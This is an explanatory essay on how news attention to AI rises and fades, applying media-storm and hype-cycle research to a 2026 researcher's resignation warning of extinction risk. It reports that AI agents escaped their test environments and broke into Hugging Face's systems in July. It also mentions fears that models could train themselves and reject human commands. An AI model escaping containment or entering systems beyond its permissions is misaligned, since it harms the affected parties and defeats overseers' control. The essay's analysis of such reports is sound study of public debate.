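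Media storms grow partly because, after a big event, editors run related stories that they would have rejected a week earlier. Outlets also follow one another because editors don't want to miss a story that their competitors are leading with. This can distort how common a problem seems. After one widely reported case of a chatbot giving dangerous advice, reporters may look for others, and readers may conclude that such cases have multiplied when only the reporting has increased.

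A storm can begin Downs's second stage without leading to the third. Reporters may run out of new angles before anyone has thought about what a solution would cost. One issue can also have several storms. American coverage of police killings surged in 2014, after an officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, and again in 2020, after the murder of George Floyd. Between the two, coverage in the *New York Times* fell back to its earlier level, although police were still killing more than 1,000 people a year. This fits poorly with Downs's expectation that attention stays higher after a peak than it was before.

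Media storms seem to affect politicians more than the same number of stories spread over a longer period. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, compared front-page stories in the *New York Times* with congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006. More coverage of a topic led to more hearings even in ordinary times, but each additional story had a larger effect during a storm. They argue that committees can hold only so many hearings, so they ignore most small signals but act quickly when a signal is very large and their rivals are already responding. They acknowledge that the data can't fully separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the events behind it.

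### The hype cycle

The technology hype cycle, devised by the consultancy Gartner in the 1990s, describes how expectations of a technology change. After an "innovation trigger", expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early users report poor performance and low returns. They then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" and settle on a "plateau of productivity". Downs's cycle describes concern about a problem, which declines because of the cost of solving it and has no similar recovery.

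The two cycles can therefore diverge. A disappointing chatbot should lower expectations of AI and make forecasts of superintelligence look less credible, while an impressive one could raise both expectations and alarm.

The evidence for the hype cycle is weak. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases, and the results did not match Gartner's reports. *Modeling Hype* describes a preliminary computer simulation in which the media amplify expectations, which overshoot, fall and recover. The simulation shows how a hype cycle could arise, but the researchers had not yet calibrated it with industry data.

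It is also hard to place AI on the curve. According to Gartner (2026), companies now worry less about whether they can build with AI than about what their systems are doing and how much they cost, which suggests disillusionment. Only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), but more than 60% expect to do so within two years, which suggests a peak. Gartner also expects organisations to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. None of these figures measures news coverage.

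### Coverage since ChatGPT

News coverage of AI had probably peaked once before ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* reviews earlier research that dates a steep rise to between 2014 and 2016. One of those studies, by Nguyen and Hekman, found that coverage in quality English-language outlets fell after 2018 and proposed that year as the peak of a hype cycle.

ChatGPT then brought a much larger rise. The GDELT Project found that online coverage of the chatbot began with its release on 30 November 2022 and picked up sharply on 4 December. Coverage then held steady until 4 January, when it began to grow almost in a straight line, though a typical media storm would already have been declining by then.

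*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* reports in its abstract a tenfold increase in media attention over the six months after ChatGPT's launch, but the monthly averages in its body rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold. The sample comes from Google searches of free news sites, and Google may favour recent articles, which would exaggerate the growth. The sample also ends in May 2023, so it cannot show whether coverage later declined.

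The same articles contain much of the alarm that Downs expected. The share with at least one expression of danger, such as a warning or a reference to risk, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because there were also far more articles, the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Two people read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from before the launch and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one reader's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud and other misuse of particular tools. References to vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, and these probably include some of the extinction warnings. The researchers did not measure whether the articles expressed confidence in a solution, so the data cover only half of Downs's second stage.

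*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,056 Dutch newspaper articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023. The coverage showed little alarm. It rose in the first months and then gradually declined, while the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell.

By early 2023, 56% of the people in the analysis had heard of ChatGPT. In each of the next three survey waves, 38%, 39% and 28% of the remaining people learned about it. If those rates applied to everyone, about 88% knew of it by the autumn. People who read outlets with more coverage tended to hear of it sooner, but exposure to the news did not change what they thought ChatGPT would do to society. Over the year, people came to expect its effect to be somewhat smaller and slightly better.

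These results suggest that the novelty of ChatGPT wore off once most people knew about it, an explanation that doesn't require Downs's third stage. But in only ten months of data, a summer lull could look like the start of a long decline. Dubèl and colleagues searched only for ChatGPT, so they would have missed a story about extinction that never named the chatbot. They also estimated each person's exposure from the outlets that person reported reading, not from the articles they had seen.

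Over a longer period and in more languages, coverage seems to have levelled off instead of fading. The GDELT Project's *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* summarises a study of 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. An initial burst driven by novelty gave way to steadier attention from institutions, with a strong emphasis on education, professional work and governance. This looks more like the end of the hype cycle than the end of Downs's cycle, though Downs also expected institutions to keep some attention alive. The study used GDELT's article data, which contains duplicates and classification errors. It also followed only ChatGPT, so coverage of AI as a whole could have kept growing as reporters wrote about rival systems.

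AI coverage in specialist outlets has also grown in steps. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) examined 22,230 articles published by ten technology sites between 2006 and July 2024, and found jumps in 2016 and November 2022. After the second jump, both positive and negative language became more common, and business and regulation took up more of the coverage. The study included only articles that the sites had filed under AI, so a jump could partly reflect editors creating an AI section or labelling more stories as AI.

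There is little evidence that each new AI model restarts the cycle. *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News* found that spikes in coverage coincided with major AI developments and policy discussions. Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, compared the language of American articles in the month before and the month after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The thesis used a collection of 14,752 articles from 14 outlets. Overall tone changed significantly only after the release of GPT-3, when it became more negative. The balance between hopeful and fearful language about the future did not reliably change after any of the three releases.

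Paluch found that the tone of AI coverage became slightly more negative between 2018 and 2024, but its language about the future became more positive, especially in politically centrist outlets.

The thesis is not evidence against surges in coverage, because Paluch measured the language of articles, not how many there were. The search also required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it missed stories that mentioned only ChatGPT or "generative AI", terms that became common just when the largest effect might have appeared.

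News from abroad can start a wave of interest in an AI product even where the product is barely available. Chen, Chen and Lu (2025) note in *Buzz Across Borders* that China led the world in searches for "ChatGPT" even though the service was barely accessible there.

None of these collections extends past July 2025. The latest, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025), counted 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream European online media from January 2022 onwards. That averages about 6,800 a month, but this doesn't show whether coverage was still rising at the end. Finding out whether overall AI coverage peaked or grew in the first eight months of 2026 would require a new count that uses the same outlets and search terms throughout.

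### Why AI may not follow a single cycle

Attention to AI can stay high even if every individual story fades quickly. Suppose each new model or incident adds a share a to AI's coverage, that this share halves every h days, and that a new event comes every d days. After many events, the share just after the latest one is the sum of what remains from all of them:

a + a × 2^(−d/h) + a × 2^(−2d/h) + … = a / (1 − 2^(−d/h))

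In an invented example, each AI event raises AI's share of all news coverage by 2 percentage points, and that increase halves every 30 days. If events come every 90 days, AI's share eventually peaks at about 2.3% after each event and falls to about 0.3% before the next. If they come every 30 days, it eventually peaks at 4% and falls only to 2%. Stories fade just as fast in the second case, but a reader would see AI in the news all the time.

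Studies may find both declines and growth in AI coverage because they track different things. The Dutch study followed one product and found that interest waned, while an archive of all AI news also includes every later product and incident. Downs expected attention to an issue to fade because other issues compete for it, but new AI stories often replace old ones.

The calculation assumes that events do not compete for coverage and that each has the same effect, and neither is quite true. Two releases in one week may have to share the same news space, a tenth chatbot is less surprising than the first, and incidents vary in severity. Still, the frequency of events could explain much of the difference between AI and the problems Downs had in mind.

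Extraordinary forecasts can lose coverage while AI as a whole gains it. Suppose AI makes up 1% of all news coverage and 10% of AI stories are about extinction forecasts, or 0.1% of all news. If AI later grows to 5% of the news but only 1% of AI stories are about extinction forecasts, their share of all news halves to 0.05%. These numbers are invented, but such a shift is plausible because much AI coverage since ChatGPT has been about business, education and regulation.

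Extinction forecasts may therefore fit Downs's cycle better than AI as a whole does. In 2023 they brought alarm and a fairly confident political response, including an international summit in Britain and a government institute to test AI models. By the Paris summit of February 2025, many governments were talking more about investment and competition than about catastrophe, which resembles the stage when people realise the costs of solving a problem. The British institute survived the change, as Downs would have expected, although the government replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". The match is only rough, because none of the studies above counted extinction stories separately from month to month.

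Downs also thought that parts of an old problem could return in coverage of another problem that was dominating the news. A forecast of superintelligence could return this way in a story about layoffs or a cyberattack, even if the story never mentioned "extinction". A researcher who searched only for that word would record a continuing decline in coverage.

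## Why did a resignation in September 2026 lead the news?

Jacob Coxon was 27 and almost unknown to the public when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from huge amounts of text, and had spent about three years in total at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Reports of how long he worked at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. His warning was not new, so its content cannot explain why it spread so far.

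### From the first post to the network news

Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the first of his seven posts on X. In the posts, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself, and claimed that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid. In one, he suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

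Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, replied the same evening, about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the times encoded in X's post numbers. He wrote that Coxon was right, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10% within the next decade". He gave no calculation for this estimate. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan that was "clearly on track". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, soon dropped that qualifier and summarised the reply as an admission that Anthropic had no plan yet.

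Television took up the story the next day. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) is an interview with Amrith Ramkumar, the *Journal* reporter who had spoken to Coxon. It seems to have opened the programme, and it ran for 7 minutes and 11 seconds, roughly 14% of the total for the eight segments PBS lists. Only a report on the lasting psychological impact of the 9/11 attacks was longer. Coxon appeared on CNN that night, and The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative outlet, complained that a "random guy" was on nearly every channel as an expert. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* also lists interviews with *Wired*, *TIME* and Axios, and notes that Coxon had a Wikipedia article within a day.

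Most reports gave the number of views near the top, but their figures differ. Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Us All,' Publicly Quits* gave 86 million on the morning of 9 September, while PBS still gave 70 million that evening. The same day, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave more than 110 million. By the morning of 13 September, paddo counted 169 million. ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report on a Los Angeles station's website, treated the views as more than 100 million people, although one person can account for several views.

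If Harding's and paddo's figures are right, half of the post's views in its first five days came in roughly the first half-day. The post gained 110 million views on the first day, but only about 15 million a day between Axios's count and paddo's. Online interest in it was therefore falling fast before the big network programmes led with the subject.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, renewed the story over the weekend. On 12 September he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Both men worried about AI that improves itself and about the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but they disagreed about the remedy. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and he proposed that Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators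 watched. Coxon had objected to private companies making such decisions at all.

On 14 September, Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with the words "Doomsday warning!" and the news that leading AI developers wanted a slowdown. The next day, David Muir opened ABC's *World News Tonight* by reporting that President Trump had rejected the warnings while three rival AI companies agreed on the need to slow down. *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026), a hostile Fox News column, quotes both openings.

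NBC led with the developers speaking out, and ABC led with the conflict between them and the president, who called the danger a "hoax". Neither led with the resignation itself. Coxon's posts had started these events, but other people's responses gave editors something new to report a week later. Hilgartner and Bosk described this kind of feedback between public arenas, and none of the five earlier warnings produced as much of it so quickly.

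The details became less accurate as the story spread. Muir attributed the 10% figure to "a former AI researcher", although it was Hubinger's and he still worked at Anthropic. The PBS presenter also misattributed it, naming Coxon. Merging the two men made a better story, since one person had both given up his job and made the estimate, but it hid the more surprising fact that the estimate came from someone who had stayed at the company.

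### The July break-in

When *Wired* asked Coxon why his warning had spread when similar ones had not, he said it was basically "a question of timing" and pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped test environments and entered real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations.

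The break-in gave editors a dated event with an identifiable victim, which a forecast does not. On *Today*, Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic* said people should be extremely worried and described the break-in to explain why. Ramkumar also named the hacking incidents as one reason the story succeeded. The Daily Wire objected that hacking a well-known website is very different from hacking critical infrastructure. That objection fairly limits what the break-in proves about extinction, but it does less to undermine the claim that the break-in made extinction easier to report.

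AI was already in the news for other reasons. Alongside its report on Coxon, ABC7 listed stories about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion and about restrictions on AI in New York and Los Angeles schools.

Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the public became more receptive to warnings about AI after the Hugging Face break-in and a result by OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. There is much less evidence that the Navier–Stokes result mattered. The broadcasters and Coxon himself cited the break-in when they explained the moment, and a mathematical breakthrough is hard to show on television. The result may still have persuaded people who follow AI closely that progress was fast, and some of them were the first to pass on Coxon's posts.

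Lichtenberg also points to a slower change, the growing opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. In the first quarter of 2026 local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Polls suggest that most Americans had turned against data centres by the spring. This opposition could have made people more willing to believe the worst of AI companies. But worrying about an electricity bill is very different from fearing extinction, and nobody has shown that the people who opposed data centres were the ones who shared Coxon's posts.

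The timing is another problem for this explanation. The July letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, which asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, came soon after the break-in, when conditions for coverage should have been just as favorable. Its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, yet it got far less attention than Coxon did. The break-in may have been necessary for the television coverage, but it was not enough to produce it.

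### Confirmation from inside the company

According to paddo, the posts spread so widely because of the replies. After earlier resignations, the companies' senior staff had mostly kept quiet. This time Hubinger agreed in public, and two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account in the posts, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution", and two of OpenAI's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down.

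The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who have hidden an opinion start to voice it once they see others doing so. The term fits Coxon's claim that executives were more frightened than they admitted. It may also explain why a few replies could matter so much, since each would have made the next less risky to write.

According to Ramkumar, Coxon's colleagues could have distanced themselves from him after the *Journal* published its story, leaving reporters with one disgruntled former employee against a company. Hubinger's reply prevented the story from being dismissed that way. It also gave journalists a number from a named person with relevant expertise. Coxon could not easily have done so, because he had worked on building models, not on making them safe.

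Insiders had confirmed the danger before, however. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. The heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement the same year. Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secret about what AI's leaders believe. The new element was probably the combination of an accusation and a prompt admission. Hubinger was agreeing with a charge against his own employer, whereas the 2023 signatories had warned about a technology.

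Axios offers a simpler explanation, which is that millions of people had never heard that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. If so, the admission shocked the public because it was new to them, though specialists already knew it. This would also explain why the reaction puzzled technology reporters, including Gizmodo's writers, who were "gobsmacked" at the response to something they considered not news.

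### How much was planned?

Coxon clearly planned some of the publicity. He gave the *Journal* its exclusive in advance, and three AI policy accounts shared his thread within 15 minutes. The same day, Joe Rogan's popular podcast released an episode with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Campaigners had also been building an audience for months. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who normally made videos about romance novels or technology tips learned how to talk about human extinction.

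Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that the resignation was part of a larger plan. He says Coxon feared advanced AI long before joining OpenAI and belonged to a network connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. In his view, Coxon chose the timing and the network supplied a practised media strategy. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears seem sincere.

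Lambert thinks there was "opportunistic media coordination" but no mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the posts, which he considers normal practice. He also suspects that politicians then took up an issue that was already gaining attention. paddo also treats the *Journal* story as an ordinary press embargo, and sees much weaker evidence for the claims about who funded whom. The newsletter Obsolete describes the wider accusations as conspiracy theories.

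Advance planning can explain why the story spread quickly at first and had the backing of a respected newspaper. It explains much less about the size of the response, because campaigners had planned the earlier warnings too. The Center for AI Safety prepared a press release and a list of famous signatories, and MIRI had a publication date and a publisher. If coordination were enough, at least one of those warnings should have had a comparable effect. Lambert's strongest point is that nobody involved, including Coxon, seems to have expected such a large response. The Rogan interview may have helped by reaching people who don't follow AI news, but there are no figures on how many listeners then read or shared the posts.

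The accusation that Coxon hoped to profit is also weak. He left before his Anthropic shares vested and told Axios that he would therefore not gain if his warnings raised the company's value. His allies may still have had aims of their own, though wanting new laws is different from wanting money.

### Chance and the arithmetic of sharing

Lichtenberg also considers that the reach may have been partly an accident. In an information cascade, people see that many others have endorsed something and stop relying on their own judgement, so early endorsements can lead to more. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe a related process, the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

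A simple model shows how much small differences can matter. Suppose every 1,000 views of a post lead, through reposts and recommendations, to r × 1,000 more views. If V is the first audience and r is below 1, the total is

V + rV + r²V + … = V / (1 − r)

In an invented example, a post starts with 600,000 views. If r is 0.9, it ends with 6 million, about as many as Jan Leike's resignation post got in 2024. If r is 0.9965, it ends with about 171 million, close to Coxon's figure. The post is only 11% more contagious in the second case but gets 28 times as many views. When r is close to 1, the hour of posting or one celebrity's repost can greatly change the total. Any of the other explanations could do the same, so luck and real causes are compatible explanations here.

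Repost counts suggest that X's distribution of the post also mattered. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about 5,000 reposts and 1 million views in two days, or five reposts per thousand views. Coxon got 164,000 reposts and 169 million views in five days, or about one per thousand. Since Sharma's post was reposted more often per view, Coxon's extra reach probably came from larger accounts and from X recommending the post to strangers. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and a post's first readers tend to be followers who share readily.

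Chance is a much less convincing explanation for the coverage by NBC and ABC. Their editors chose the story on particular days, for reasons that are fairly clear from the openings of their reports. But online luck could have brought Coxon to their attention, and the view count became part of the story. An editor who doubts a prediction about 2030 may still consider its hundred million views newsworthy.

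### A closer match

Sharma's resignation is a better comparison than Leike's because Sharma left the same company in the same year, also warning of danger. But much else changed between February and September. The break-in had happened, opposition to data centres had grown, colleagues spoke up, and the *Journal* reported the story first. Sharma's message also differed from Coxon's. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril", while Coxon accused two named companies and gave the end of the decade as a possible date.

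Two other cases, an essay by the technology executive Matt Shumer and the July letter, help a little. Shumer published his essay on X in February 2026, predicting that AI would disrupt almost all office work. It drew more than 55 million views in 24 hours, according to *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026).

| Case | After the July break-in? | Support from inside the companies | Planned publicity | Reported reach |
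|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma's resignation, February 2026 | No | Little public support | Not known | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Shumer's essay, February 2026 | No | Not relevant, since it made no accusation | Not known | More than 55 million views in 24 hours |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Yes | More than 1,100 signatories | Yes, as with any joint letter | No comparable count |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Yes | Hubinger and others within hours | Yes, a newspaper exclusive | 169 million views in five days |

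Shumer's essay, an AI forecast, spread very widely on X before the break-in and without anyone confirming it. It was about jobs, and readers may find it easier to imagine losing their jobs than human extinction. The letter drew no comparable response, although it followed the break-in and had the support of insiders. However, it had no single protagonist, and its request for tools to pace development was much milder than an accusation of gambling with lives.

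Four cases are too few to separate the causes, because the four explanations can combine in 16 ways even if each is simply present or absent. Coxon's case had the first three, and nobody can observe the fourth directly. Sharma's lacked at least one and probably two. Any one of these differences could account for the gap in coverage, or they might matter only in combination. For example, a reply from Hubinger might carry more weight because readers remember the break-in.

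Hourly view counts from X could narrow this down by showing whether Coxon's post was already spreading quickly before Hubinger replied or only began to do so afterwards. Researchers could then compare all public resignations from AI companies, recording for each whether colleagues agreed and whether a newspaper had the story in advance. They would still have only a handful of cases, and they couldn't treat them as independent because the later ones would follow the earlier ones.

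On the evidence available, the break-in and the response of Anthropic's people best explain why television took the warning seriously. Planned publicity probably explains the quick start, and luck probably explains some of the very high view count. This is a judgement that a good hourly record could overturn.

### How quickly did the story fade?

The post's views dropped off within days, but the news coverage lasted longer. On 24 September, Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, described as part of the "tail end" of the news cycle a Fox News interview in which Coxon praised Trump as someone who could make a deal with China. No published data seem to track the story's airtime, article counts or searches from September to December, so how quickly attention faded is unknown.

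If Bode is right, the story lasted about two weeks, which is typical of the media storms that Litterer, Jurgens and Card found in American news. Less typically, coverage came in two bursts, one on 9 September and another in the network openings five or six days later. A researcher who measured only the second burst would miss how much it depended on Amodei's essay and the president's reply.

Later events gave reporters reasons to return to the subject. On 9 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, and they accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Like Coxon's case, this one involved named insiders and an open conflict. But the dispute was mostly about how the three had handled sensitive information and dealt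 with an outside evaluator, so it could be a large story without reviving the forecast of extinction. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November, over the July break-in, also concerned a past event rather than a forecast.

Researchers could use the television archive described earlier to test for a revival. They would measure weekly airtime separately for Coxon's name, for AI mentioned near words such as "extinction" or "kill all humans", and for AI in general. A rise in the second measure after 9 October would mean the firings had brought back the forecast. A rise in the third alone would mean AI was in the news for other reasons. A search for Coxon's name alone would probably show a steep decline and miss any revival under someone else's name.

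### Did the press spread the industry's alarm?

Bode argues that the technology industry got the press to repeat "doomsday gibberish" without evidence. He thinks such talk exaggerates what AI can do, prepares the way for laws that protect large companies, and distracts people from pollution, job losses and the failings of regulators. In June, three months before the resignation, the computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar argument in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), urging AI leaders to stop issuing catastrophic warnings about their own products.

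Critics on the right made a related complaint about television. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) points out that the journalists covering the story had little idea how serious the threat was, since the experts disagreed, and argues that the volume of coverage added to the sense of crisis. The second Fox News column accuses the networks of broadcasting forecasts instead of facts.

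This criticism is partly right. Hubinger's 10% is a belief, and repeating it on several channels adds no evidence for it. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and that the most extreme view reached the public because fear is the simplest story to tell. He would prefer a debate about AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons. *Today* asked a magazine journalist to assess the forecast, but a researcher who disputed it could have given viewers some idea of the disagreement.

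Bode overstates his case when he says the press told the public that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone. Coxon warned about systems that companies might soon build, whether or not they were conscious. On PBS, Ramkumar explained that researchers fear models could train themselves and learn to reject human commands, but he said the forecasters did not necessarily consider this likely. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, often accuses companies of raising such alarms to shape regulation in their own favour. Asked whether companies do this, Ramkumar replied that Coxon had left and had nothing obvious to gain.

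That reply defends Coxon but does not address the companies. Amodei could agree with him and go on building AI without losing much, and a reputation for making dangerously powerful products may even attract investors. The better defence of the coverage is that it was about whether the companies were sincere. Coxon claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and reporters could check that by asking them. Several said under their own names that they did believe it, which was news whether or not they were right.

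Reporters had much less evidence about what AI will do than about what developers believe. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that Coxon failed to say what people should do about the danger. Coxon did suggest a temporary ban and international coordination, but these were a small part of a thread that most viewers knew only from its most frightening line.

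## How much does it matter who speaks?

Jacob Coxon's warning spread partly because a colleague still at Anthropic agreed with it, and it led network newscasts after company heads and the president responded. Journalists tend to choose which views to report based on what officials are arguing about, and the public often judges how serious a problem is by what prominent people say about it. Both ideas come from studies of government policy, and they fit AI imperfectly because many of the people who warn about AI also sell it.

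### Indexing

Bennett (1990) argued that American journalists "index" the range of views in their stories to the range of views in mainstream government debate. When officials agree, critics mostly disappear from the news, however many citizens share the critics' opinion. Bennett tested this on the *New York Times'* coverage of American funding for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. Opposition appeared often while Congress was fighting over the money and faded when congressional opponents gave up, although polls still showed that most Americans disliked the policy.

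Reporters have practical reasons to rely on officials. Officials are available every day, editors accept them as legitimate sources, and their decisions affect what happens next. A reporter who quotes a critic with no official allies may look partisan.

The indexing hypothesis has a strict and a loose version. Suppose 90 of 100 senators oppose a limit on AI and 10 support it. Under the strict version, about a tenth of the opinions journalists quote will favour the limit. Under the loose version, official debate only sets the bounds of respectable opinion, so journalists may give both sides equal space. Dramatic events can override indexing. After the Viet Cong's Tet Offensive in 1968, reporters quickly concluded that American policy was failing. *Unamerican Views* uses an international comparison to argue that the hypothesis does not describe journalism outside the United States.

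The indexing hypothesis predicts little coverage of extinction from AI while officials ignore the subject and much more once they argue about it. But the argument of September 2026 began inside companies. The hypothesis fits this case only if company heads count as officials of a kind, which is reasonable because they decide what to build and reporters depend on them for access. Stretching the hypothesis this way makes it harder to refute, though.

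### Elite cues and climate change

An elite cue is a signal from a prominent figure about whether an issue matters and what to think of it. The best evidence on how such cues affect concern about a distant, technical danger comes from research on climate change. In *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, Carmichael and Brulle combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2013 into a quarterly measure of Americans' concern and tested how closely it followed extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, elite cues, campaigning by advocates and their opponents, and the economy.

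Their method, structural equation modelling, estimates several relationships at once, so a cue can affect concern directly and also by generating coverage. In an invented example, one unit of elite cues raises concern by 0.3 directly. It also raises coverage by 0.5, and each unit of coverage raises concern by 0.4. The total effect is

0.3 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5

A study that looked only at coverage would credit the media with an effect that began with politicians.

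Carmichael and Brulle found that media coverage had an important influence on public concern about climate change, but that coverage was itself largely a result of elite cues and the economy. Elite cues, advocacy, weather and the economy all affected concern, while giving the public scientific information had no effect. Brulle's earlier *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, which covered 2002 to 2010, also found a large effect of elite cues. Statements by Democrats in Congress raised concern, and Republican votes against environmental bills lowered it.

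The earlier model explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern, according to State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University site, but a model with many variables and only a few dozen quarters of data can fit well by chance. The two studies' findings on weather also differ, with the earlier one finding no effect. Politicians may talk about climate change because voters already care about it, in which case public concern would explain some of the apparent effect of what politicians say.

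Climate change resembles AI risk in that few people can check the forecasts and the worst harm lies in the future. But American parties had taken opposing sides on climate by 2002, so voters could learn what to think from a speaker's party, whereas members of both parties were asking for action on AI in September 2026. Climate scientists also agree far more than AI researchers do, and oil executives did not say on television that their product might kill everyone, as some AI executives have. The climate studies make it plausible that politicians will eventually do more than expert reports to raise or lower concern about AI, but they can't show what happens in a two-week media storm.

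### Whom reporters quote about AI

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles about AI in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students recorded whom each article cited and whether it stressed AI's benefits or its costs. Of the articles, 46% mostly stressed benefits and 37% mostly stressed costs, but the balance depended heavily on whom the articles cited.

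| People cited in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the AI product discussed | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested people, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| Current company or business staff | 155 | 51% | 30% |
| Researchers and engineers outside companies | 134 | 43% | 34% |
| Former company employees | 32 | 31% | 56% |
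| Government officials and politicians | 35 | 14% | 63% |
| Activists | 8 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Each article in the sample falls into exactly one of the first three rows, but it can appear in several of the others because it may cite several kinds of people. "Invested" covers anyone developing or selling the product, including university researchers describing their own system.

Sources do not necessarily cause an article's tone. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the maker, and one investigating a biased algorithm will call its critics. The *Wall Street Journal*, the most positive of the three papers, also supplied nearly half the articles. Reporters could also add criticism themselves when they quoted only people with a stake in the technology. Among such articles, 38% in the *New York Times* still stressed costs, usually for this reason, compared with 7% in the *Wall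 Street Journal*.

Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared. In those years, stories that quoted only an AI company were usually optimistic. By September 2026 the companies were also a main source of alarm, so a story that quoted nobody else could be very dark, but readers would still get only the company's account of its own technology.

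### Insiders who resign

An insider who resigns over safety usually has no public office, so indexing gives reporters little reason to keep quoting them unless someone more powerful responds. But inside knowledge and a visible sacrifice give them an advantage over other critics. American courts, which usually exclude second-hand testimony, make an exception for some statements against the speaker's own interest, on the theory that people rarely make them unless they believe them. Similarly, in a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts but very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

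Probability theory shows why. The odds that a speaker believes a warning, once they have given it, are

odds beforehand × P(warns, if they believe it) / P(warns, if they don't)

Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an AI employee sincerely fears extinction. Resigning in public is a sacrifice, so perhaps 20% of sincere employees would do it and only 1% of insincere ones. Because sincere employees are 20 times as likely to resign, a resignation raises the odds to 5 to 1, and the listener should now be about 83% sure. A chief executive gives up less by issuing a warning. If 50% of sincere executives and 25% of insincere ones would issue one, a listener who also started at 20% should be only about 33% sure. These numbers are invented, but the resignation would still be stronger evidence than the warning under many other choices.

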